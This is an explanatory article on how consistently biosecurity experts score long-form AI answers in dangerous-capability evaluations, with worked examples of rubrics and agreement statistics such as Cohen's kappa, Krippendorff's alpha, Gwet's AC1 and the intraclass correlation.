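# Inter-rater reliability among biosecurity experts scoring long-form AI answers

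## What expert graders do and why their agreement matters

Inter-rater reliability is how consistently different people, working independently, score the same work. It became a practical problem in biosecurity, the field that works to prevent the accidental or deliberate spread of dangerous organisms, once AI developers and governments began testing whether language models could help someone make a biological weapon. Some of those tests require a long written answer, such as a plan or a laboratory protocol (step-by-step instructions for an experiment), which can't be marked against an answer key. Instead, specialists called graders read the answer and score it using a rubric, the written rules for what earns each score. If two graders would give the same answer very different scores, the published result depends partly on who graded it.

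### Why the answers are long

Short questions are an easy way to test a model's knowledge of biology, because a computer can mark them in seconds and anyone can compare one model with another. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, estimated that such tests made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They found that models scored close to the maximum on most of the public tests. They argue that a poor result is reassuring but a good result is ambiguous, because real laboratory work has complications that the questions leave out.

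In *Long-Form Tasks*, written for what is now the UK AI Security Institute, Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink point out that short questions test what a model knows but are a poor test of whether it can plan, which is what someone at a laboratory bench would need from it. They therefore give the model a goal and ask for complete instructions. One harmless example is to make a petunia resist a pesticide without letting the new gene spread to other plants. A good answer has to put the gene in the chloroplast, because pollen rarely carries chloroplast DNA, set out the laboratory work in order, and explain what to do when a step fails. The researchers expected good answers to run past 3,000 tokens (word fragments), about ten times the length of an ordinary answer, and thought a perfect one would take a human expert several hours.

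Long-form answers take other forms too. In *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), the model receives a scientist's question and a published protocol, and must extend or change the protocol and explain why. Troubleshooting tasks describe an experiment that has gone wrong and ask for advice. OpenAI rewrote an existing multiple-choice test of protocol errors as open questions to make it harder and more realistic, as McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, their proposed standard for reporting such tests. The longest answers are whole plans. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that ten biologists with PhD-level training each had up to 16 hours to write one with the model's help, so the graders read the joint work of a person and a model.

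Grading these answers takes specialists because a protocol can read well and still fail on one wrong temperature, and because there are usually several good ways to do the job, only some of which the rubric's writers thought of. Pencharz and colleagues found that an autograder, a language model that scores answers against a rubric, gave low marks to valid methods missing from the rubric and occasionally credited an answer with information the answer did not contain. For some questions, very few people could grade better than an autograder. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes a set of 70 open questions on biology that only a small number of experts know.

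Human scoring is slow and expensive, and *ABC-Bench* (2026) ranks it as the worst option, for use when neither full automation nor a validated autograder will work. Autograders still require experts, because a specialist with a rubric has to check them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes checking an autograder for long-form biological risk questions against a single trusted biosecurity expert, then revising the rubric based on that expert's feedback. A check against one expert can't show whether a second would have agreed.

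### What a rubric looks like

Rubrics differ a good deal in how much they leave to judgement. Pencharz and colleagues score answers from 0 to 10, and each score requires everything the lower scores require. An answer below 5 lacks something essential and would fail, while one at 5 or above counts as feasible, meaning that the protocol could work if carried out. *BioMARS 2.0* (2026) scores ordinary laboratory protocols on five dimensions, for a maximum of 100 points. On two of the five, graders start from full marks and deduct one to four points for each defect. Anthropic's April trial of virology protocols used 96 points plus 18 "critical-failure gates", errors that would each make the whole procedure fail. Anthropic's red-teaming experts, who probe a model for dangerous abilities, used a much looser scale for feasibility, from 0 for fundamental errors across several steps to 3 for a plan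 that a motivated expert could carry out without significant changes.

The design decides how much a single difference of opinion costs. On a ladder, two graders who disagree about one low rung can end up far apart. Pencharz and colleagues give the case of two answers that both score 2 for want of the same component, though with it one would have scored 3 and the other 8. For the better answer, then, a dispute over that one component is worth six points out of ten. Under the deductions in *BioMARS 2.0* a dispute over one defect is worth at most four points in a hundred. (This is also why Pencharz and colleagues report a second score that gives partial credit.)

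### One grading job from start to finish

Suppose a test asks for a protocol to put a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, into harmless laboratory *E. coli*. Biology students do this in their first year. The plasmid carries a gene for resistance to the antibiotic ampicillin, so only bacteria that have taken up the plasmid will grow on a plate containing ampicillin.

The answer is two pages long. The first steps are to thaw specially prepared cells on ice, add the plasmid, wait half an hour, warm the tube to 42 °C for 45 seconds and put it back on ice. The remaining steps are to add nutrient broth, let the cells recover for five minutes, spread them on ampicillin plates and look for colonies in the morning. The answer omits the ampicillin concentration and a control plate, which would show whether the antibiotic was working, but it includes advice to start again with fresh cells if nothing grows.

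The organisers remove anything that shows who or what wrote the answer, then send the answer to two graders, who work alone. The rubric has five criteria, each worth 0, 1 or 2 points, and a total of 5 or more counts as feasible.

| Criterion | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Handling of the cells | 2 | 2 |
| Heat step | 2 | 2 |
| Recovery time | 2 | 0 |
| Antibiotic plates | 1 | 1 |
| Controls and troubleshooting | 1 | 0 |
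| Total | 8 | 5 |

Most of the gap comes from the recovery time. Grader B has spent years working with kanamycin, an antibiotic that stops bacteria from making proteins. Cells need about an hour to build up resistance before going on a kanamycin plate, so a five-minute recovery would ruin the experiment. Grader A works with ampicillin, where recovery time matters far less. The remaining point of difference comes from the rubric, which requires "controls and troubleshooting" but doesn't specify how to score an answer with only one of them, so A gave half marks and B gave none.

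Both graders judge the protocol feasible, but B's score is barely high enough. If B had deducted one more point, the graders would have disagreed about feasibility, which is what the test is meant to determine.

### Three kinds of disagreement

Nobody can tell from one answer why A and B differ in general. B may be strict about everything, care about different things from A, or have been tired that afternoon. Finding out takes several answers, so here are A's scores for four protocols, with three possible sets of scores from B.

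| Protocol | Grader A | B, if merely stricter | B, if B ranks differently | The stricter B, a month later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| 4 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

Grader B scores every protocol three points lower than grader A. This is a difference in leniency, a grader's tendency to score everything higher or lower than other graders do. Both graders rank the protocols in the same order, so the gap doesn't matter for choosing between them. But it does affect which ones pass. With a pass mark of 5, A passes three protocols and B passes two. Some agreement formulas count a constant gap as disagreement and others ignore it, so a published agreement figure means little unless the report also names the formula.

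In the next column, B's average is the same as A's, 6.75, but B ranked protocol 2 first and A ranked it third. Subtracting a constant from one grader's scores can't remove this disagreement. The graders hold different views of what makes a protocol good, and someone has to find out whether one of them made a mistake or both have a point.

The last column shows the stricter B scoring the same four protocols a second time, having forgotten the first scores. The average is the same, but every score has shifted by two points and the order has changed. Anyone who saw only A's scores and B's second set would conclude that A and B rank protocols differently. Organisers can distinguish inconsistency within one grader from disagreement between graders only by mixing some already-graded answers in with the new ones. Real scores usually mix all three problems.

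### Agreement and accuracy

Reliable scores can still be invalid, meaning that they don't measure what they are meant to, which here is whether the protocol would work. If a second kanamycin specialist replaced Grader A, both graders would give 0 for recovery time. They would agree perfectly but both be wrong, because a student who followed the protocol would probably find colonies on the plate the next morning. Both graders could also pass a protocol that would grow no colonies, if the answer said to use kanamycin plates for this ampicillin plasmid and neither grader checked.

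A strict rubric can raise agreement but lower validity. The petunia rubric required answers to name the exact vector, the piece of DNA that carries the new gene into the plant. Human graders who kept to the wording marked answers down for leaving it out. Pencharz and colleagues asked whether naming the vector made the experiment more likely to succeed. That is a question about validity, which agreement between graders cannot answer.

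Still, reliability limits validity. Two graders whose scores are both close to the truth must also be close to each other. When their scores differ widely, at least one grader is wrong, and the scores alone can't show which. Under the standard theory of testing, if the graders' errors are random and reliability is 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect, a single grader's scores can't correlate with the truth at more than about 0.7, the square root of 0.5.

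The direct way to check validity is to carry out the protocol. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes testing the scores from its ten-point rubric by carrying out selected protocols in a laboratory. Nobody can do this with a plan for a weapon, so for the most dangerous tasks agreement between graders is often the best evidence available, even though it is evidence of reliability rather than validity.

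Someone who can write a sound protocol may still be unable to carry it out. The Institute found that non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put 153 novices in a laboratory for eight weeks, and the advantage mostly disappeared. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of those with models and 6.6% of those without. Only nine people finished in total, and a later pooled analysis was compatible with anything from a small loss to more than a doubling of success, so the trial doesn't show that models are useless at the bench. It does suggest caution about treating a high written score as a sign that the experiment would succeed.

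### How scores become decisions

Developers can compare the scores with a danger threshold. In the April system card, Anthropic had more than a dozen experts rate the model's uplift, the help it gives beyond what people already had, from 0 to 4. A median of 2 or more would be a meaningful sign that the model could help people with basic training make known weapons. For the higher threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapon, the sign would be a 4 from at least a third of the experts and no fewer than three. One unusual grader has little effect on the median, but the count of 4s depends more on how lenient the graders are, because a panel that never gives top marks will produce no 4s whatever the model can do.

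Disagreement between graders is a bigger problem when the panel is small. In Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, two chemistry experts rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Each expert rated a scenario they had developed with the model, so the gap might reflect differences between the graders or between their sessions. In *Review of the CB risk determination*, outside reviewers accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the model fell short of the higher threshold, but objected that it relied too heavily on subjective judgements from so few people.

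Outsiders sometimes don't know what score would mean that a model had crossed a threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's finding that no report from one of its expert exercises had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. He agreed that the model had not crossed the threshold, but complained that nobody had explained what score would have. Without knowing that score, a reader can't judge whether a two-point disagreement between graders matters. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state which results would count as cause for concern and, where people did the scoring, how closely they agreed.

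The other main use is the uplift study, an experiment comparing people who have an AI model with people who do not on the same task. In Anthropic's virology trial, participants using Claude Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical failures per protocol, and Anthropic had said beforehand that it would consider fewer than 1.8 notable. Ordinary disagreement among graders seems unlikely to have changed which side of that threshold the result fell on, since they would have had to find two or three fatal errors in the typical protocol that weren't there. The comparison between groups is more vulnerable to disagreement because there were only twelve people in the Mythos Preview group and six in the internet-only group. Inconsistent grading adds noise that can hide a real difference between groups this small, and differences in leniency can create a false one. If the generous Grader A scored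 every protocol from the people with a model and the stricter Grader B scored all the rest, the model would appear to add three points out of ten even if the two sets of protocols were identical.

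## Calculating agreement between graders

The simplest measure of agreement is percent agreement, the share of answers that got the same verdict from both graders. If two graders independently judge whether each of ten protocols is feasible and give the same verdict on eight, their percent agreement is 80%.

| | B: feasible | B: not feasible |
|---|---|---|
| A: feasible | 4 | 1 |
| A: not feasible | 1 | 4 |

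If two graders give the same yes/no verdict on eight of ten protocols, their agreement is 80%. Some of that agreement could be due to chance, since two people tossing coins would match on about half of the protocols. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a survey for researchers who label text, point out that chance agreement shrinks as the number of categories grows. With three equally popular categories, random verdicts match only a third of the time. So 80% agreement on a yes/no verdict is much less impressive than 80% on a ten-point rubric, and the two figures can't be compared directly.

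### Correcting for chance

Statisticians have proposed a great many corrections. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, cite a 1988 comparison of 43 measures for unordered categories alone. Cohen (1960), in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales*, introduced the best known of them, Cohen's kappa:

κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

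Aₒ is the observed agreement and Aₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator, Aₒ − Aₑ, is how far the graders' agreement exceeds chance, and the denominator, 1 − Aₑ, is the most it could exceed chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance agreement gives 0, and agreement worse than chance gives a negative value.

Aₑ depends on how often each grader says yes. In the table, A and B each call half the protocols feasible. If their verdicts were independent, both would say yes to 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of protocols and no to another 25%. Aₑ is therefore 0.5, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.60.

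Krippendorff's alpha uses the same idea but starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. For two graders, yes/no verdicts and no missing scores, Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives a short form that anyone can work out by hand:

α = 1 − (n − 1) × d / (n₀ × n₁)

Here n is the total number of verdicts from both graders, n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of noes and yeses, and d is the number of protocols on which the graders disagreed. The example has 20 verdicts, with ten noes and ten yeses, and two disagreements, so alpha is 1 − 19 × 2 / 100 = 0.62. Alpha is 0.02 higher than kappa because it corrects for small samples.

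Kappa and alpha also differ in principle, because kappa calculates chance agreement from each grader's verdicts separately, whereas alpha uses all the verdicts pooled together. Suppose A had said yes and B had said no in both disagreements. Grader A would then be more lenient, with six yeses to B's four. Kappa would rise from 0.60 to 0.62, while alpha would stay the same. Hayes and Krippendorff object to kappa's rise because a systematic difference between graders is evidence of unreliability and shouldn't improve the figure.

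Artstein and Poesio recommend alpha or one of its close relatives for establishing whether other graders using the same rubric would produce the same scores. They also partly defend kappa, with the example of two stock analysts, an optimist and a pessimist. When these two recommend the same share, their advice deserves more trust than the same advice from two optimists. That is a reason to trust particular verdicts, but it doesn't help to establish whether scores are reproducible. Artstein and Poesio add that the choice between kappa and alpha rarely makes much difference in practice, and that the difference shrinks as the number of graders grows.

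### When nearly every plan fails

The choice of measure matters far more when the verdicts are lopsided. If the same two graders score ten harder protocols and each approves only one, but not the same one, they both reject eight and split on two. They still agree on 80% of the protocols, even though they never approve the same one.

| Measure | Both yes 4, both no 4, split 2 | Both no 8, split 2 |
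|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | −0.11 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.62 | −0.06 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

Kappa drops below zero because chance agreement is now so high. Each grader says no for 90% of protocols, so if their verdicts were unrelated, both would say no for 81% of protocols and both would say yes for 1%. Aₑ is therefore 0.82, slightly more than the 0.80 the graders achieved, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = −0.11. Alpha falls for the same reason, to 1 − 19 × 2 / (18 × 2) = −0.06.

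AC1 moves in the opposite direction. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed it as a more stable alternative for cases in which kappa gives odd results. It has the same form as kappa but a different chance level. For yes/no verdicts this is

Aₑ = 2π(1 − π)

where π is the share of yeses among both graders' verdicts. (For q categories, add up π(1 − π) over all of them and divide by q − 1.) The reasoning is that graders guess only when an answer is hard to judge. If almost every verdict is a no, most of the answers were probably easy, so luck explains little of the agreement. In the lopsided example π is 0.1 and Aₑ is 0.18, so AC1 is (0.80 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.76.

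Biosecurity graders' verdicts are likely to be lopsided. Every report in the Anthropic exercise that Mowshowitz discussed would have fallen short of a pass mark of 5. If two graders reject all ten protocols, kappa and alpha are undefined because both divide zero by zero, whereas AC1 is 1, which indicates perfect agreement. A developer reporting on a weak model could truthfully publish either a very high or a very low agreement figure from the same verdicts.

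Statisticians disagree about whether Cohen's kappa or Gwet's AC1 is the fairer measure of agreement. Gwet (2002), in *Kappa Statistic is not Satisfactory for Assessing the Extent of Agreement*, argued that kappa's limitations made it a poor measure. The criticism is persuasive, because kappa can fall below zero even when two graders agree on eight answers out of ten, which seems too low. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (2013) favored AC1 after comparing the two on clinicians' assessments of 67 patients for personality disorders.

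Artstein and Poesio think the low kappa is surprising but right. Reliability means being able to tell the categories apart, and when one category is very common, graders can agree most of the time without doing so. The remaining test is whether they agree on the rare category. Artstein and Poesio show that when both the rare category and disagreements are uncommon, kappa is close to the proportion of one grader's rare-category answers that the other grader also put there. Suppose that out of 100 protocols, both graders approve 5, each approves 2 that the other rejects, and both reject 91. Each grader has approved 7, and the other agrees on 5 of them, or 71%, which is close to the kappa of 0.69. In the lopsided example of ten protocols, the proportion is zero because each grader rejected the protocol the other approved.

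A harder problem for AC1 is that a high value on lopsided verdicts can't establish that the graders were able to recognise a feasible plan. If two graders each approve a random 10% of protocols without reading them, they will agree on 82% by chance. Kappa is 0, as it should be for verdicts that carry no information, but AC1 is 0.78, higher than in the worked example. At an approval rate of 5%, AC1 would be about 0.90.

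For most biosecurity tests, this seems to favour kappa or alpha, because the rare feasible plan is the main concern. But the choice depends on the claim. If a developer claims only that nearly all of a model's plans fail, two experts independently rejecting the same eight out of ten supports that claim, and a kappa of −0.11 alone would mislead readers. A kappa of −0.11 also doesn't prove that the graders are incompetent, because with ten protocols and one approval each, the only possible values are −0.11 (if they approve different protocols) and 1 (if they approve the same one).

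The best remedy is to print the four counts, from which readers can calculate every measure in this section for yes/no verdicts. A report can also give agreement separately for each verdict. Agreement on yes is twice the number of joint yeses divided by the total number of yeses from both graders, and agreement on no is calculated the same way. The balanced example gives 80% for both verdicts. The lopsided one gives 89% for no and 0% for yes, which describes the situation better than any single coefficient. Percentages based on loose definitions of consensus are much less useful, since two out of three graders always match on a yes/no question. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports that at least two of three experts matched on 92% of multiple-choice items, while alpha was 0.34.

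Organisers can also change the set of answers they use to test reliability. Artstein and Poesio cite Krippendorff's rule that each category should appear often enough to produce at least five agreements by chance. If half the protocols are feasible, 20 are enough, because both graders would say yes to a quarter of them by chance. If a tenth are feasible, 500 are needed. No biosecurity panel is going to read 500 protocols, so it is sensible to add some sound protocols for harmless work to the set. The report then has to make clear that the resulting kappa applies to this mixture, not to the model's answers alone.

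### Ordered scales

There is only one way to disagree about a yes/no verdict. On a scale from 0 to 3, a 2 against a 3 may be a quibble, whereas a 0 against a 3 means that one grader thinks the plan is hopeless and the other thinks it would work. Plain kappa counts both as one disagreement. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, fixed this by giving partial credit for near misses:

κw = 1 − Σ(w × o) / Σ(w × e)

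For every possible pair of scores, o is the share of answers that got that pair, e is the share expected by chance, and w is a weight for how serious the disagreement is. An exact match normally has a weight of 0. For other pairs, analysts usually set w to the size of the gap between the two scores (linear weights) or its square (quadratic weights).

Here are two graders scoring ten plans for feasibility from 0 to 3.

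| Plan | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Grader B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The two graders match on six of the ten plans and are one point apart on the other four. Plain kappa is 0.47. With linear weights, the average gap is 0.4 points, against 1.2 expected by chance, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.4 / 1.2 = 0.67. With quadratic weights, the average squared gap is also 0.4, but 2.3 is expected by chance, so weighted kappa is 0.83. All three figures are correct. A report that gives "weighted kappa" without naming the weights is incomplete, because the choice between linear and quadratic weights changes the result by 0.16 here.

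Alpha takes the order of a scale into account in how it measures the distance between two scores. For unordered categories, any two different scores are a distance of 1 apart. For numerical scores, the distance is the squared difference. For ranks, Krippendorff counts all the scores given between the two ranks, adds half of the scores given at each of the two, and squares the total. In his worked example, 9 scores are 1s, 13 are 2s, 5 are 4s and 3 are 5s. Before squaring, the distance between 1 and 2 is therefore 11, while the distance between 4 and 5 is 4. A disagreement in a crowded part of the scale counts for more because it changes the order of more answers.

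None of these distances reflects what a particular step on the rubric means. On the ten-point scale that Pencharz and colleagues used, graders who give a 4 and a 5 disagree about whether the protocol could work, while graders who give an 8 and a 9 disagree about how good a workable protocol is, though both pairs are one point apart. Organisers could give more weight to the step across the pass mark, but their coefficient would then not be comparable with anyone else's. Artstein and Poesio warn that different distances produce different alphas from the same data, which makes the values hard to interpret. It's simpler to report agreement separately for the full scale and for the verdict of feasible or not.

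### Several graders and missing scores

Cohen's kappa and weighted kappa are for two graders who have both scored every answer. Expert panels rarely meet that condition, because graders run out of time or skip answers outside their specialty, and with long protocols, panels often divide the reading. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians marked AI answers, but most questions went to only two of them at first, and the physicians could abstain.

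Alpha can still be calculated in this case because it needs only pairs of scores for the same answer. Dₒ is the average distance between those pairs, weighted so that each score counts equally regardless of how many graders read the answer. Dₑ is the average distance between all pairs of scores pooled from the same set of answers, regardless of which answer each score came from. Answers with only one score are excluded from both calculations because they have no pairs to compare.

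Krippendorff's example has four people scoring twelve items from 1 to 5, with 7 of the 48 scores missing. Another score can't be used because it is the only one for its item, which leaves 40. Alpha is 0.743 if the scores are treated as labels, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks and 0.849 if they are treated as numbers. Alpha rises because most disagreements are between neighbouring scores.

Kappa also has versions for several graders, but their names are confusing. Artstein and Poesio explain that the best-known version, which Fleiss published in 1971 as kappa, calculates chance agreement from the pooled verdicts, so it is really a relative of alpha. Other researchers calculate Cohen's kappa for each pair of graders and average the results, as Philipp and colleagues did for the correctness of answers. If a report gives only "kappa = 0.6" for a panel of five, the number could therefore be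 at least two different statistics. AC1 has extensions for several graders too, and *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter from Gwet's handbook, also covers missing ratings.

### Numerical scores and leniency

The usual measure for numerical scores, such as points out of 100, is the intraclass correlation (ICC). Scores vary because some answers are better than others, because some graders are more lenient than others, and for other reasons, such as a grader's particular dislike of one answer. The ICC is the share of this variation that comes from real differences between answers. Its two main versions differ in whether they count differences in leniency as error.

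Absolute agreement: ICC = V(answers) / [V(answers) + V(graders) + V(remainder)]

Consistency: ICC = V(answers) / [V(answers) + V(remainder)]

V stands for variance, the standard measure of spread. In this example, grader B scores every protocol exactly two points higher than grader A.

| Protocol | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 5 | 6 | 8 |

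The Pearson correlation between the two graders' scores is 1, because one set is a straight-line function of the other. The variance between answers is 2.5. The graders' averages are 4 and 6, which have a variance of 2, and there is no residual variance. The consistency ICC is therefore 2.5 / 2.5 = 1, and the absolute-agreement ICC for a single grader is 2.5 / (2.5 + 2) = 0.56.

Statistical software usually calculates the ICC from an analysis of variance, which produces a mean square for answers (MSR), one for graders (MSC) and one for the remainder (MSE). With n answers and k graders, the consistency ICC is (MSR − MSE) / [MSR + (k − 1) × MSE]. The absolute-agreement version adds k × (MSC − MSE) / n to the denominator. In this example, the three mean squares are 5, 10 and 0, so the consistency ICC is again 5 / 5 = 1 and the absolute-agreement ICC is again 5 / (5 + 4) = 0.56.

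The choice between absolute agreement and consistency depends on how the scores will be used. Comparing scores with a fixed danger threshold requires absolute agreement, because a constant gap between graders changes which protocols pass. The gap doesn't change their order, so the consistency coefficient would still be 1 and would hide the problem. Absolute agreement is also safer when different graders read different answers, since leniency then gets mixed up with quality. Consistency is enough if both graders score every answer and the only aim is to rank the answers or compare two groups.

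Krippendorff's alpha for numerical scores is stricter still. It is 1 minus the ratio of the variance within answers to the variance of all the scores together, which here is 1 − 2 / 3.33 = 0.40. Alpha treats the graders as interchangeable, so a constant gap between them counts as disagreement. Cronbach's alpha, an unrelated and very common statistic, measures consistency and would be 1 for these scores. Hayes and Krippendorff consider it unsuitable for showing that graders agree, since it ignores how far apart their scores are. If a paper reports "alpha" without saying which one, readers can't tell whether it measures agreement or consistency.

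A report should also say whether its ICC describes one grader's scores or the average of several, since averaging usually raises the figure.

The ICC has a problem similar to the one with lopsided verdicts, because it falls when the answers are close in quality, even if the graders' errors stay the same size. Suppose the graders are equally lenient and their errors have a variance of 1. If the answers range from terrible to excellent and have a variance of 4, the ICC is 4 / 5 = 0.80. If all the answers are about equally poor and have a variance of 0.25, the ICC is 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.20. In small samples the estimate can even fall below zero, as it did in *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), where two experts scored 21 AI-written research analyses. It helps to report the average gap between graders in points as well, because it doesn't depend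 on the range of the answers.

The table sets out which measure fits which kind of grading.

| Measure | Best suited to | Graders | Missing scores | Does a constant leniency gap lower it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Yes/no verdicts, alongside another measure | Two, or averaged over pairs | Uses the pairs available | Yes |
| Cohen's kappa | Yes/no verdicts and unordered categories | Two | No | Yes, but partly discounted |
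| Weighted kappa | Ordered scales | Two | No | Yes, but partly discounted |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any of these, and numerical scores | Two or more | Yes | Yes |
| Gwet's AC1 | Yes/no verdicts and unordered categories, with a caution about lopsided ones | Two or more | In extended versions | Yes |
| ICC, absolute agreement | Numerical scores | Two or more | Not in the basic formula | Yes |
| ICC, consistency | Numerical scores used only for ranking | Two or more | Not in the basic formula | No |

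Krippendorff's alpha is the natural default when several experts grade on an ordered rubric and some scores are missing. Like the other agreement measures, it assumes that the graders worked independently. If they discussed the answers before scoring, these measures can still be calculated, but they no longer show whether two new graders would agree.

### How much a small sample can show

Ten protocols are very few. In the balanced example, if grader B had changed one of the two disputed verdicts, kappa would have been 0.80 instead of 0.60. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of values that are reasonably compatible with the data. A common approximation for kappa starts with its standard error:

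SE = √[Aₒ × (1 − Aₒ) / (n × (1 − Aₑ)²)]

Here n is the number of answers, and the 95% interval is kappa plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For ten balanced answers, the standard error is √[0.8 × 0.2 / (10 × 0.25)] = 0.25. The interval runs from 0.10 to 1, with the upper end capped at kappa's maximum, so it covers nearly everything from agreement barely above chance to perfect agreement. With a hundred answers and the same proportions, the interval narrows to between 0.44 and 0.76. Narrowing it to plus or minus 0.1 would take about 250 answers, far more than most panels of specialists could read.

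The approximation is rough for small samples and worse for lopsided ones. Hayes and Krippendorff recommend bootstrapping for alpha. A computer draws thousands of random samples, with repeats, from the pairs of scores the graders gave, calculates alpha for each sample, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. In their example, five people scored the tone of 40 newspaper articles on a four-point scale, and 41 of the 200 possible scores were missing. Alpha was 0.76, with an interval from 0.71 to 0.81. They also calculated about a 1% probability that the true value was below 0.70 and a 95% probability that it was below 0.80. Publishing these probabilities is more useful than publishing alpha alone, because readers can apply their own standards.

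A test showing that agreement is significantly better than chance is easy to produce but far less useful. Cohen regarded that result as trivial, since anyone who employs trained graders expects their agreement to be well above chance.

Gwet (2008), in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters*, points out that the standard methods for estimating uncertainty account for the choice of answers but ignore the choice of graders. A kappa from two virologists who trained in the same laboratory might therefore have a narrow confidence interval but be a poor guide to how well two other virologists would agree. Only more graders, not more answers, would help with this.

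### Where the labels and cut-offs come from

Papers often describe kappa values in words, such as "substantial agreement". These labels come from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. They called values below 0 poor, up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. They needed consistent labels for discussing one example, and they called the divisions "clearly arbitrary". They did not derive the ranges from data on what level of agreement leads to good decisions.

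In the paper's example, two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, sorted the same patient records into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. They chose the same class for 43% of the 149 Winnipeg patients and 48% of the 69 New Orleans patients, giving kappas of about 0.21 and 0.30. Part of the disagreement came from a difference in leniency, as the Winnipeg neurologist called 84 of the Winnipeg cases certain and the New Orleans neurologist only 44. The paper's scale labels both kappas "fair" agreement, which is generous given that the neurologists chose different classes for more than half the patients in each group.

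Other writers have since divided the scale differently. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* lists the Landis and Koch labels alongside Altman's 1991 adaptation, which calls the lowest band "poor" instead of "slight" and the top two "good" and "very good". More importantly, it says that what counts as good agreement depends on the purpose of the assessment. The labels fit other coefficients less well. For the ten plans scored from 0 to 3, agreement was moderate by plain kappa, substantial by linear weighted kappa and almost perfect by quadratic weighted kappa. The two graders who approved a random 10% of protocols without reading them had an AC1 of 0.78, which would count as substantial.

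The stricter cut-offs of 0.667 and 0.80 come from Krippendorff and from content analysis, the systematic coding of texts such as news reports. Artstein and Poesio trace how they spread. In a 1980 textbook, Krippendorff treated values above 0.80 as good and allowed only "highly tentative and cautious" conclusions between about 0.67 and 0.80. Carletta brought the rule into computational linguistics in an influential 1996 paper, and 0.67 became a sort of pass mark there. By 2004 Krippendorff was describing even 0.80 as "a pretty low standard". Neuendorf compared several proposals in a 2002 textbook and concluded that everyone would accept 0.90, most people would accept 0.80 in most situations, and there was no consensus below that. Artstein and Poesio called deciding what is adequate "little more than a black art" after a decade of experience in their field.

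The usual cut-offs for agreement statistics such as kappa are conventions from fields where a wrong label usually just weakens a research finding, and they were not developed for decisions about dangerous AI models. The raw agreement needed to reach a fixed cut-off also depends on how often the graders pass answers. A kappa of 0.80 requires two graders to agree on 90% of protocols if each passes half of them, but on just over 96% if each passes only a tenth.

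## What published evaluations report about grader agreement

The public accounts of several prominent biosecurity tests give no agreement figure, although anyone with two independent sets of scores can calculate one in a few minutes. Some also omit the number of experts who read each answer. STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, gives a useful list of what to look for.

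### What STREAM asks for

The standard has 28 criteria, and a developer's report can earn a full point, half a point or nothing on each. Three of the criteria concern human graders.

| Question | Needed for half a point | Needed for a full point |
|---|---|---|
| Who were the graders? | Their qualifications and any institutional affiliation | Also how many there were, how the organisers recruited them and any training they had |
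| How did they grade? | What the instructions and rubric contained, and whether grading was blind | Also how many independent graders scored each answer, and how the organisers settled differences |
| How far did they agree? | Whether agreement was high | An agreement statistic, or the reason why none is suitable and a description of the disagreements |

Grading is blind if the graders don't know who or what produced an answer. McCaslin and colleagues want organisers to report the number of graders because one person's mistakes or biases can distort the scores of a small group. They also want organisers to report how they settled disagreements because the method affects the final score. For example, a majority vote can override a legitimate objection, and leaving the decision to one senior expert gives that person a lot of influence.

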